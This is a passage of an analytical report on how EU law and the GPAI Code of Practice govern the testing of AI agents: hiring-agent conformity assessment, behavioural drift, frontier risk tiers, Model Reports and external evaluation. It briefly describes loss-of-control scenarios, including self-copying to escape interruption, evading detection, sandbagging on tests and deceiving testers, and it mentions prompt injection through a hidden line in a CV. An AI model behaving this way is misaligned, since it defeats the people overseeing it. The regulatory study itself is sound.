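The firm collects its evidence in the technical documentation. Under Annex IV, this file must describe the agent, how the firm developed it, the risk management system, the oversight measures, and the plan for monitoring the agent after release. It must also explain the testing procedures, the test data and the metrics, including those for potentially discriminatory effects, and contain test logs and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. An inspector can therefore check whether the firm set its thresholds before it saw the results.

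The file also covers components from other companies. The hiring firm cannot examine how the developer trained the underlying model, so it needs information from that developer. Separate rules cover the developer's own evaluation duties.

Small and medium-sized firms can complete a simplified version of the documentation on a form the Commission must provide. The Omnibus extends this option to slightly larger companies, known as small mid-caps. The Commission must also publish guidance and a template for the post-market monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. If it publishes them on that date, the hiring firm will have three months to apply them before its duties begin.

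### Who carries out the conformity assessment

With the file complete, the firm can begin the conformity assessment. Article 43 prescribes different procedures for different systems.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Who judges conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, including recruitment | Internal control under Annex VI | The provider |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
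| Other biometric systems in Annex III | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own legislation, with the AI Act's requirements added | Depends on that legislation |

Under the Act, the firm assesses the hiring agent itself. Annex VI requires it to check that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that the technical documentation shows the agent meets the requirements, and that the agent's development process and post-market monitoring match that documentation. The firm then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the agent in an EU database. It may pay an independent laboratory to test the agent, though the law does not require this, and the firm remains responsible for the result.

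Some biometric systems need an outside assessment that the hiring agent does not. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it can require more tests or run its own, and as a last resort it can ask for access to the trained model. The Commission can extend this procedure to other Annex III uses, including recruitment, through a delegated act.

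Products under Section A of Annex I follow their own legislation. Where that legislation lets manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards, the amended Article 43(3) requires them to have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Most of the Act, including Article 43, does not apply directly to products under Section B. The Omnibus has moved machinery into that section.

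Even if no outside body checks an agent before release, a market surveillance authority can challenge the firm's judgement afterwards. It can demand the documentation and the training and test data, as well as the source code if its other checks prove insufficient. It can order the firm to correct the agent, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that violates its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and for a small firm the lower figure is the limit.

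A rejected applicant can also prompt such a check by complaining to the market surveillance authority, and can ask the employer to explain the agent's role in the decision. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the agent's documentation, but under the amended Article 77 they must request it through the market surveillance authority.

An outside check may not happen, or it may come after hundreds of employers have used the agent. If the firm's thresholds were too lenient, the first evidence of this may be a pattern of complaints.

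### What harmonised standards add

The Act's requirements are broad, and *harmonised standards* are meant to turn them into technical procedures. A provider that follows such a standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The presumption begins only when the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Before publishing the reference, the Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

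In July, CEN-CENELEC announced the first standard written to support the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management systems (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. The hiring firm can therefore use it to show that it meets Article 17.

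According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft of EN 18286 requires a provider to identify every requirement that applies to its system and choose a way to meet each one. A provider could follow the standard perfectly and still choose a poor test, so compliance will not show whether the agent itself is safe enough. Nor can the provider rely on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Nannini and colleagues say it addresses risks to the organisation, not the risks to other people that the Act is meant to address.

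The standards most relevant to testing were still drafts in late 2026. The risk management draft went out for public consultation, called *enquiry*, in May, together with CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The second draft's title mentions only logging, but the risk management draft still refers to it as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. Luxembourg's standards site, Portail Qualité, lists EN 18286 as published and both drafts as under development.

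CEN and CENELEC have tried to save time by skipping the formal vote on a standard if the enquiry result is positive. They then hold comments from the enquiry for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS reports that critics think the faster process weakens consensus, and that some of the drafters expect it to harm standardisation. Under this process, the hiring firm risks building its tests around a first edition that CEN and CENELEC soon revise.

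The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites both the late standards and delays in setting up national systems for conformity assessment. The lack of standards affects a provider of biometric systems more than the hiring firm, because the provider cannot choose self-assessment until it has standards or common specifications to apply. The hiring firm can assess itself without standards, but it must then justify its methods without a presumption of conformity.

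### What the employer must assess

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that used the agent to hire nurses would therefore have to do the assessment, but a private software company that used it in the same way would not.

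The hospital would describe how it planned to use the agent, for how long and how often, and which groups it could affect. It would then identify the specific risks to those groups and explain how people would oversee the agent, how it would handle complaints and what it would do if something went wrong. It would have to send the results to the market surveillance authority, but would not need to wait for approval.

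Article 27 does not require the hospital to test the agent. In similar cases, the hospital can rely on the provider's existing impact assessments, and the amended article also lets it reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. The hospital could therefore base its assessment on a weak test by the hiring firm without noticing. It can still add information that the firm cannot, such as who applies for its jobs and how much time its recruiters have to check a shortlist.

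### Changes after the assessment

The provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is broadly an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

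The firm therefore has good reason to plan for large changes as well as small ones. If it expects to replace its model every six months, it can describe how it will do so, set limits on how much the rankings may change, and specify the tests each new model must pass. If it has planned only for small updates, a new model that ranks applicants differently may require a fresh assessment. A promise to retest whatever changes would not be enough, because it would not determine the changes in advance.

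The adopted Omnibus amends Article 111(2) so that the cut-off date for agents already on the market is the date Chapter III starts to apply, which is 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems. An agent first sold in early 2027 can therefore remain on sale to private employers without a conformity assessment until its design changes significantly. Accumulated memory alone probably would not count as a design change, so the agent's behaviour could change a lot before the requirements applied to it.

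Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change in use:

- *Anticipated adaptation*, such as choosing among documented tools or using information from the current session, is not a substantial modification if the provider has foreseen, tested and documented it.
- *Continuous learning*, in which the agent updates its model from new data, may be one if the initial assessment did not cover it.
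- *Emergent drift* includes finding new ways to combine tools or gradually changing through memory that persists between sessions. It is the hardest to classify because no single event marks the change.

The hiring agent could show all three. Choosing between its calendar and its email account is anticipated adaptation. Retraining on recruiters' decisions would be continuous learning. If it remembers that one manager tends to turn down applicants from a certain college, and gradually stops recommending those applicants, it has drifted, even though nobody has changed its code.

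Existing EU product guidance does not fit drift well. The Commission's Blue Guide, as Nannini and colleagues summarise it, treats a software change as substantial if the initial risk assessment did not anticipate it, the hazard or level of risk has worsened, and someone makes the modified product available. These conditions suit an update with a release date, but drift happens gradually in a product the employer already has.

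Nannini and colleagues propose that providers save versions of the agent's memory, tools and policies at regular intervals, compare its behaviour with the results of the original assessment, and reassess it when a measure passes a set limit. This would help, but detecting small changes requires checking many tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% at the 5% significance level, the firm would have to check about 2,300 tasks before the change and 2,300 after it. Someone would also have to decide which of the rankings were wrong.

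The core argument, that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently comply with the Act, is sound. If a firm cannot detect that its agent has changed, it can hardly show that the agent still performs consistently, that relevant changes can be identified from its logs, or that the original assessment still applies. However, this is an interpretation of the Act's requirements, not a ruling by a court or regulator.

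The word "currently" is also too strong. Nannini and colleagues described the requirements as already binding in April 2026, but the rules don't apply to recruitment agents until well after that date.

The conclusion also covers fewer agents than it may seem to, because a firm does not have to trace every change if it can prevent the harmful ones. It could erase the hiring agent's memory after each vacancy, restrict the agent to a fixed list of tools, and keep the model unchanged between assessments. The agent would still vary from one run to the next, but testing can measure that variation. Nannini and colleagues themselves cite work by Rath that measures drift in multi-agent systems, which suggests that some drift is traceable, even if current monitoring tools are not designed to detect it.

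The claim is therefore convincing for an agent that has lasting memory, a freely expanding set of tools and no reliable way to compare its current behaviour with the behaviour that was assessed. Such an agent could still reach employers after December 2027, because the firm that sells it also judges whether it complies. A firm that missed a change in the agent's behaviour could sign the declaration of conformity in good faith, and an authority might discover the problem only after job applicants complain.

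## What the EU requires before a frontier model is released

The frontier developer's duties are already in force. The central provision is Article 55, which covers only models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
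- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay; and
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run, how long to run them or what result is good enough. The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure for complying with it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter in July 2025 as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

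In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

These duties also apply when a developer offers the model only inside its own agent. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and sells that system or puts it into service. An exception for some purely internal systems does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer may therefore have placed a new frontier model on the market once its staff in the EU start using it as a coding agent.

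Before release, a signatory must complete the Code's full cycle of risk assessment and mitigation. During development, it also runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as when the model reaches a certain amount of training computation. These tests need not meet the Code's standards of rigour, but a worrying result can require a deeper assessment.

### Identifying the risks

Under Measure 2.1, every signatory must assess four *specified systemic risks*:

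- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*: the model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon much easier for malicious people to design or obtain.
- *Loss of control*: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
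- *Harmful manipulation*: the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Biased CV ranking would probably not qualify because it is not specific to the most advanced models, even though the Code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk. The hiring firm would have to address that bias under the rules for high-risk systems.

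The procedure covers agents mainly through Appendix 1.3, which lists features of a model and its surroundings that can create systemic risk. Many of these features distinguish agents from chatbots.

| Type of source | Examples relevant to agents |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Operating autonomously, planning over long periods, using tools and computers, evading human oversight |
| Propensities | Disregarding legal duties, resisting changes to its goals, colluding with other AI systems |
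| Affordances and context | Access to tools, computing power or other AI systems; the level of human oversight; the number of users |

An *affordance* here is something the model's situation makes possible, such as the example model's permission to use a mouse and keyboard on a customer's computer. The model's ability to operate them is a capability.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios that describe how the harm could happen (Measure 2.2). In a cyber offence scenario, a criminal group might give the model a stolen password and tell it to encrypt a hospital's files. In a loss of control scenario, the model might copy itself to a rented server during a long programming task so that nobody can interrupt it. The developer decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, but both must be appropriate to the risk.

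### Testing the model as an agent

The chapter applies to providers of models, not of AI systems. However, recital (b) states that the assessment should include the system architecture, other software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee them. A developer that plans to release computer-use tools therefore cannot rely on tests in a chat window.

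The elicitation rules in Appendix 3.2 require tests to match what malicious users could do with the model and how it is expected to be used. For the hospital scenario, testers might write a scaffold, give the model hacking tools, let it run for days and fine-tune it to stop refusing. If the criminals in the scenario could do all this, a test with only a few direct requests would underestimate the risk.

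The expected use covers integrations the developer plans or is considering. It also covers integrations the developer knows customers already use with similar models, unless it can rule out similar use of the new model. For example, if customers ran the previous model in teams of twenty agents that divided up programming work, the developer would have to test an equivalent arrangement. It would not have to anticipate a setup that nobody could reasonably foresee.

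Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have three qualities. *Internal validity* means that the result is accurate for the test setting. The developer can support this with large samples, repeated runs and a close reading of what the model did. *External validity* means that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, so the developer should document how the test environment differs from the real world. *Reproducibility* means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data and methods. An agent that recognises a test and underperforms can undermine all three.

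The Code also requires testing teams to have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question, and gives a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field as indications of this. Teams must get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power to repeat long runs, and engineers who can find software faults that lower the model's score. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for testing for most risks and methods. Part of the testing must be open-ended, to look for behaviour that nobody thought to measure.

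The developer then combines the test results with other information, such as incident records and expert interviews, to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. The estimate can be qualitative, and the Code's examples include a risk matrix with the entries "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Two developers with the same test results could therefore report risks in forms that the AI Office would find hard to compare.

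### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The signatory sets out its criteria for acceptable risk in its *Safety and Security Framework*, which describes how it manages systemic risk across its models. For each of the four specified risks, the signatory must define measurable *tiers* in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The Framework also describes the safeguards that the signatory will need at each tier and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

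The developer must include a safety margin when it compares a model with the tiers, in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests missed part of what it can do, or someone gets around its safeguards.

Suppose the frontier developer's next cyber tier begins when a model can break into half of a set of simulated company networks without human help. To leave a margin, the developer treats the tier as reached at 40%. The model breaks into 12 of 40 networks, or 30%. With so few networks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%, so the true rate could be above 40%. A better scaffold might also have raised the score.

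The model stays in the lower tier if the developer compares the 30% figure with its threshold, but moves up and needs stronger safeguards if the developer uses the upper end of the interval. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin that accounts for uncertainty, but lets the developer choose the margin's size and which figure to compare.

In May, OpenAI (2026), a signatory, published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of its Framework. The summary's tiers for cyber offence and loss of control show that the assessment depends closely on what a model can do as an agent.

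| Tier | Cyber offence | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no more help than public sources, or material technical help with known attack methods | Completes complex tasks but falls short of experts; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Greatly helps small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection |
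| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can escape control undetected |

OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. As a safety margin, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, but the public summary does not include them. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on the scores, expert advice and the quality of the tests. Outside readers therefore cannot check whether a particular model belongs in a tier, although they can see what the tiers mean.

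The summary contains no tiers for harmful manipulation, although this is one of the four specified risks and Measure 4.1 allows a developer to use other criteria in place of tiers only for risks outside those four. Unless the full Framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office contains the missing tiers, OpenAI does not appear to follow the Code on this point. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit, because the success of an influence campaign depends on accounts, audiences and repetition that a laboratory test can only imitate.

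Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with developing, offering or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that they will soon become so, it must take steps to make them acceptable before it proceeds. These steps can include withholding the model, restricting who may use it, or withdrawing a model already on the market.

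The rule is firm, but the developer applies it to its own findings, using its own criteria. A developer that finds the risk acceptable does not need approval, or even a reply, from the AI Office before releasing the model.

### Adding safeguards and repeating the assessment

If the example model moves into the higher cyber tier, the developer could train it to refuse more requests, monitor its inputs and outputs, or at first limit the computer-use tools to vetted customers. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to withstand attack and to suit how the developer releases the model. For example, a filter on the developer's servers would be of little use if people could download the model and run it without the filter.

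The measure's examples also include techniques for safe "ecosystems of AI agents", such as model identification, specialised communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. Model identification could let the hiring agent tell that another agent had sent it an application. A signatory can release a model for use in agents without any of these techniques if it has other appropriate safeguards.

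The Code also requires security measures against model theft and escape. These must at least protect the model against a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also protect against insiders, including AI models. The Code lists sandboxes, which are closed environments such as virtual machines, as a way to reduce the risk of a model copying itself out of the company. A model less capable than one that anyone can download is exempt from the security commitment.

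After adding safeguards, the developer identifies and analyses the risks again and makes a new decision, but it can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. For the example model, the developer would have to rerun the attacks on the simulated networks with the new safeguards in place and try to break those safeguards. It could probably keep its analysis of nuclear risks.

The Code lightens the requirements for a model that is *similarly safe or safer* than an earlier one. The developer must expect no materially different risk scenarios, and the new model must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. The earlier model must have gone through the full assessment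 or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. A developer can use the lighter requirements for one risk and not another.

Comparing agents by benchmark scores could be misleading. A model might answer the same questions as its predecessor but persist much longer when a tool fails. The model would not qualify if the developer knew this and could foresee that it materially increased the risk. But the developer might not know if its light benchmarks never tested persistence.

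### The timetable

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* notes that the provider must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk. Under Article 52(1), the provider must do this within two weeks of the model meeting the criterion for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will meet it. Notification starts the Code's timetable. The table ignores public holidays and uses an invented case in which the developer notifies the Commission on 6 September 2027 and releases the model on 15 November.

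| Step | Deadline | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the Framework internally | Four weeks after notification and at least two weeks before release | 4 October 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted Framework | Five business days after confirmation | 11 October 2027 |
| Finish the full risk assessment | Before release | 15 November 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release | 15 November 2027 |
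| Deliver a delayed Model Report, if the conditions allow | Up to 15 business days later | 6 December 2027 |
| Update the Model Report for one of the developer's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions | 15 May 2028 |

Both deadlines for the Framework apply, so the developer has to meet the earlier one. The two-week rule sets the earlier deadline only if the developer releases the model within six weeks of notifying the Commission.

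The developer may submit the Model Report late only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe any material changes to the risk landscape, but it need not contain the evaluation results. The AI Office could therefore first see those results three weeks after the public starts using the model. The developer must still complete its tests and make its decision before release.

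A model already on the market can need a new assessment because of how people use it. The Code's grounds for updating the report include access to more tools, more computing power when the model runs, and material changes in the systems that contain it. A developer that changes the model must finish the assessment and update the report before offering the new version to customers. Adding computer use to a model that previously only wrote text would very likely count as such a change.

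OpenAI's summary is less strict than the Code about the six-month update. The Code waives the update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed, whereas OpenAI says it will consider an update unnecessary if capabilities have not *materially* changed. A model newly connected to a payment system might have the same capabilities but a new affordance. OpenAI does commit to updating the report when integrations into its systems materially increase risk, which would cover the more serious cases.

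### What the Model Report must contain

The Model Report has to explain how the developer reached its decision and provide enough evidence for the AI Office to question it. It must include:

- a description of the model, its training, its expected uses and the versions on offer, together with the system prompt and the principles it is meant to follow;
- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold;
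- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and how the developer ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited;
- the safeguards and their limitations, the security measures, and plans for developing the model over the next six months; and
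- available reports from external evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none.

Small companies can provide less detail. The developer may redact the copy for the AI Office only where national security law requires it. The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets in that copy.

For an agent, a sample may be the complete record of a task, including every command the model gave and every result it received. Such records can show that an agent succeeded by cheating, or failed only because a tool crashed. But five of them are unlikely to show rare behaviour. If an agent deceives its testers in 2% of runs, five random samples have about a 10% chance of including a case, and 100 samples have about an 87% chance.

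The Code partly makes up for this by also requiring the developer to submit any record that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and to provide a sufficiently large number of random samples if the AI Office asks. However, the first requirement helps only if the developer notices the deception and recognises its importance, and the second helps only if an official becomes suspicious enough to ask for more samples, possibly after reading five ordinary ones.

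### Who makes the decision inside the company

Since the developer judges its own model, the Code is meant to separate the people who assess the risk from those who profit from a quick release. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, monitoring how the company handles it, and checking that the whole process works. Signatories can meet this requirement in part by assigning oversight to a board committee and monitoring to a senior executive who is not also responsible for research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this measure as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification, and offers a detailed checklist.

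At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU, oversees systemic risk there. This division may make it easier for staff to object to a release, but everyone involved works for the company or sits on one of its boards. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, warned that fierce competition could lead companies to release products without enough testing, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*.

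Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers testing a model decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, in addition to reporting technical findings. She argues that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make the decisions visible without prescribing them.

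This claim is too strong, because signatories must justify their criteria in the Framework, explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed, and keep a record of key decisions that the AI Office can request. But Martino Lena is right that important choices can go unnoticed. In the example with 40 simulated networks, the developer would report a 30% success rate, but the Code does not expressly require it to explain why it stopped at 40 networks or say how many scaffolds it tried before choosing one.

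### What a company building on the model does not receive

Even if the frontier developer has assessed the model thoroughly, the hiring firm may receive little of the evidence it needs. Under Article 53, the developer must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. Hogan Lovells' chart *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) distinguishes this information, which Annex XII lists, from the fuller technical documentation in Annex XI. Annex XII covers matters such as the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input formats and training data, but does not require the developer to hand over its systemic-risk evaluations.

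The Model Report goes to the AI Office, so the firm has no right under the Code to see it. It also cannot demand the sample records, the full Framework or the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It may find some of the results in public documents. For example, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) lists model documentation, system cards (public reports on a model's testing and safeguards) and safety information among the resources the company provides to customers.

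Even the full report would give the hiring firm only some of the information it needs. It might show that the model resists hidden instructions on web pages when it runs in the developer's scaffold. The firm would still need to check whether its own scaffold passes a hidden line in a CV to the model as an instruction, and what the agent can then do with the email account.

### Developers that have not signed

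In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek were not on the list. The Safety and Security chapter is not currently relevant to some signatories, such as smaller companies without a model that poses systemic risk.

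A developer that has not signed the Code of Practice has the same duties under Article 55. Until it can follow a harmonised European standard, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. It could use its own testing procedure and report format, but would have to persuade the Commission that they meet the Act's requirements. The Commission says signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty.

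Signing the Code does not prove compliance, because the developer must also do what it requires. The Code does not provide the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, so the Commission can still conclude that a signatory's tests were inadequate.

The main practical difference before release is that signatories commit to giving the AI Office a Model Report by the release date. If the example developer had not signed, it would still have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks. It would also have to keep its technical documentation, including its evaluation results, up to date and give it to the AI Office on request.

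## How outsiders check a model provider's evaluations in the EU

The developer writes the Model Report and wants to sell the model, so the report's value depends partly on who else can check it. Independent evaluators can test the model before release but have no say in whether it is released. The European Commission can question the developer, run its own tests and restrict the model's sale, usually after release.

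### Independent testing before release

Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to have independent external evaluators, as well as its own staff, test its model. This duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so a signatory might need one evaluator to test for cyber offence and another for biological weapons.

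An evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and suitable information security. If it needs to see commercial secrets, it must agree to protect them. The developer chooses the evaluator and explains the choice in the Model Report. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train the next model to pass the same tests.

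Suppose the outside evaluator breaks into 20 of the 40 simulated company networks, while the developer's own team broke into 12. In its submission to the AI Office, the developer must include any available report from the evaluator, as far as confidentiality allows, and say whether and how the results influenced its decision to release the model. The AI Office would probably see the discrepancy, but the developer could still release the model if it concluded that its safeguards made the risk acceptable.

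The AI Act does not explicitly require external testing. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation without mentioning outsiders, and recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing". The firm commitment to use external testers is in the Code. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, nevertheless told ECO that the Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use them. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that internal tests are enough, but it would have to persuade the Commission, which assesses its compliance.

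### The exception for similarly safe models

A signatory can skip outside testing for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model and both models meet the Code's conditions.

| Model | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Reference model | It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. |
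| New model | As described earlier, it has no materially different risk scenarios, at most minor increases in benchmark scores, and no known differences that materially raise the risk. There are also no other reasonable grounds to think the risk materially higher. |

The developer must also allow a wide enough margin for measurement errors and missing information, and justify its use of the exception in the Model Report.

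These conditions do not require an outsider to have tested the reference model. A model from before July 2025 may never have been independently tested, although this matters less as frontier models become more capable than earlier ones. A newer model that was itself covered by the exception also appears to qualify as a reference if its provider completed the rest of the assessment.

This could allow a developer to go through several releases without outside testing. Suppose outside evaluators test the first model, which breaks into 12 of the 40 networks, and each of the next three models breaks into one more than its predecessor. A difference of one network is well within statistical noise, so the developer could call each increase minor. The fourth model would break into 15 networks, or 37.5%, just below the 40% at which the developer applies its next risk tier, and no outsider would have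 tested any model since the first. The AI Office could object that the increases were material when added together, but it would have to notice the pattern across four reports.

Light benchmarks may also miss an increase in an agent's persistence. New tools are harder to overlook, because the developer would know about them and would have to consider whether they increased the risk.

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, including outside testing. Throughout that time, customers could be using a model that outsiders have not tested, unless the developer finds that the risks have become unacceptable.

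### The exception when no evaluator is available

The second exception applies if the developer fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A developer that relies on this exception must account for the extra uncertainty of having no external evaluation when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

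This exception is reasonable because few organisations can test whether a model helps with nuclear or biological weapons, and fewer still can do so securely. But the developer sets the terms of the call. It could offer too little money, demand a start date that no laboratory can meet, or require a confidentiality agreement that a serious evaluator would refuse to sign. It could then truthfully report that no qualified evaluator had accepted.

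A call for evaluators on unworkable terms would be weak grounds for using the exception, because the Code requires developers to give evaluators adequate time and resources. The developer must also explain in the Model Report how it met the exception's conditions. However, the AI Office may not receive that explanation until the day of release, or up to three weeks later if the Office has allowed a delay.

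The Code does not specify how much the missing test should change the decision. In the example, the developer could lower the threshold for its next tier from 40% to 25%, which would put the model in the higher tier, or it could keep the threshold at 40% and add a sentence about uncertainty.

### What evaluators need to see

Under the Code, external evaluators should get the same kinds of resources as internal teams, including time and access. If they can't test a version of the model with few safeguards, they may not be able to tell whether the model is unable to plan an attack or is refusing to.

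Evaluators have often had much less time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an evaluator can run its existing tests, but it will struggle to build a scaffold for the new model, find out why runs failed, and repeat them. This is likely to make a model look less capable as an agent than it is.

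The Code defines "appropriate" measures in terms of best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods, but does not specify what access each would involve. Charnock and colleagues propose three corresponding access levels.

| Access level | Access to the model | Main information | Time | Proposed match in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers and chain of thought; use versions without refusal training; turn off filters | System prompt, tools and permissions, safeguards, and the developer's assertions about its own results | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
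| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tune the model, change how it selects its output, and see output probabilities and filter responses | AL1, plus tool configurations and a detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | AL2, plus full access to the model's internal activity and training signals | AL2, plus the scaffold's architecture, the contents of training datasets, and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative methods |

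Deeper access can reveal rare behaviour that sampling misses. If a model produces a dangerous command once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator at AL1 would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At AL2, the evaluator could calculate the probability of that command from the model's output probabilities. This helps less with long tasks, which an agent could complete through too many different sequences of commands to check them all.

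Evaluators get access to the scaffold's architecture only at AL3, which makes agents harder to test at the lower levels. There, evaluators would know which tools the model can use, but might have to guess how the developer's software breaks up tasks or recovers from errors. If they built a worse scaffold, they could underestimate what the product can do when customers receive it.

Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code. They reason that signatories must give evaluators the model's least protected version and its chain of thought after release, so withholding them before release would make little sense. This is a convincing reason to provide at least AL1, but AL1 is probably too low as a general minimum. Appendix 3.5 requires outsiders to follow the rest of Appendix 3 when testing, which includes using at least state-of-the-art elicitation and names fine-tuning as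 one method. Evaluators cannot fine-tune the model at AL1. The Code also lists internal activations and gradients, which belong to AL3, among the kinds of access that may be appropriate.

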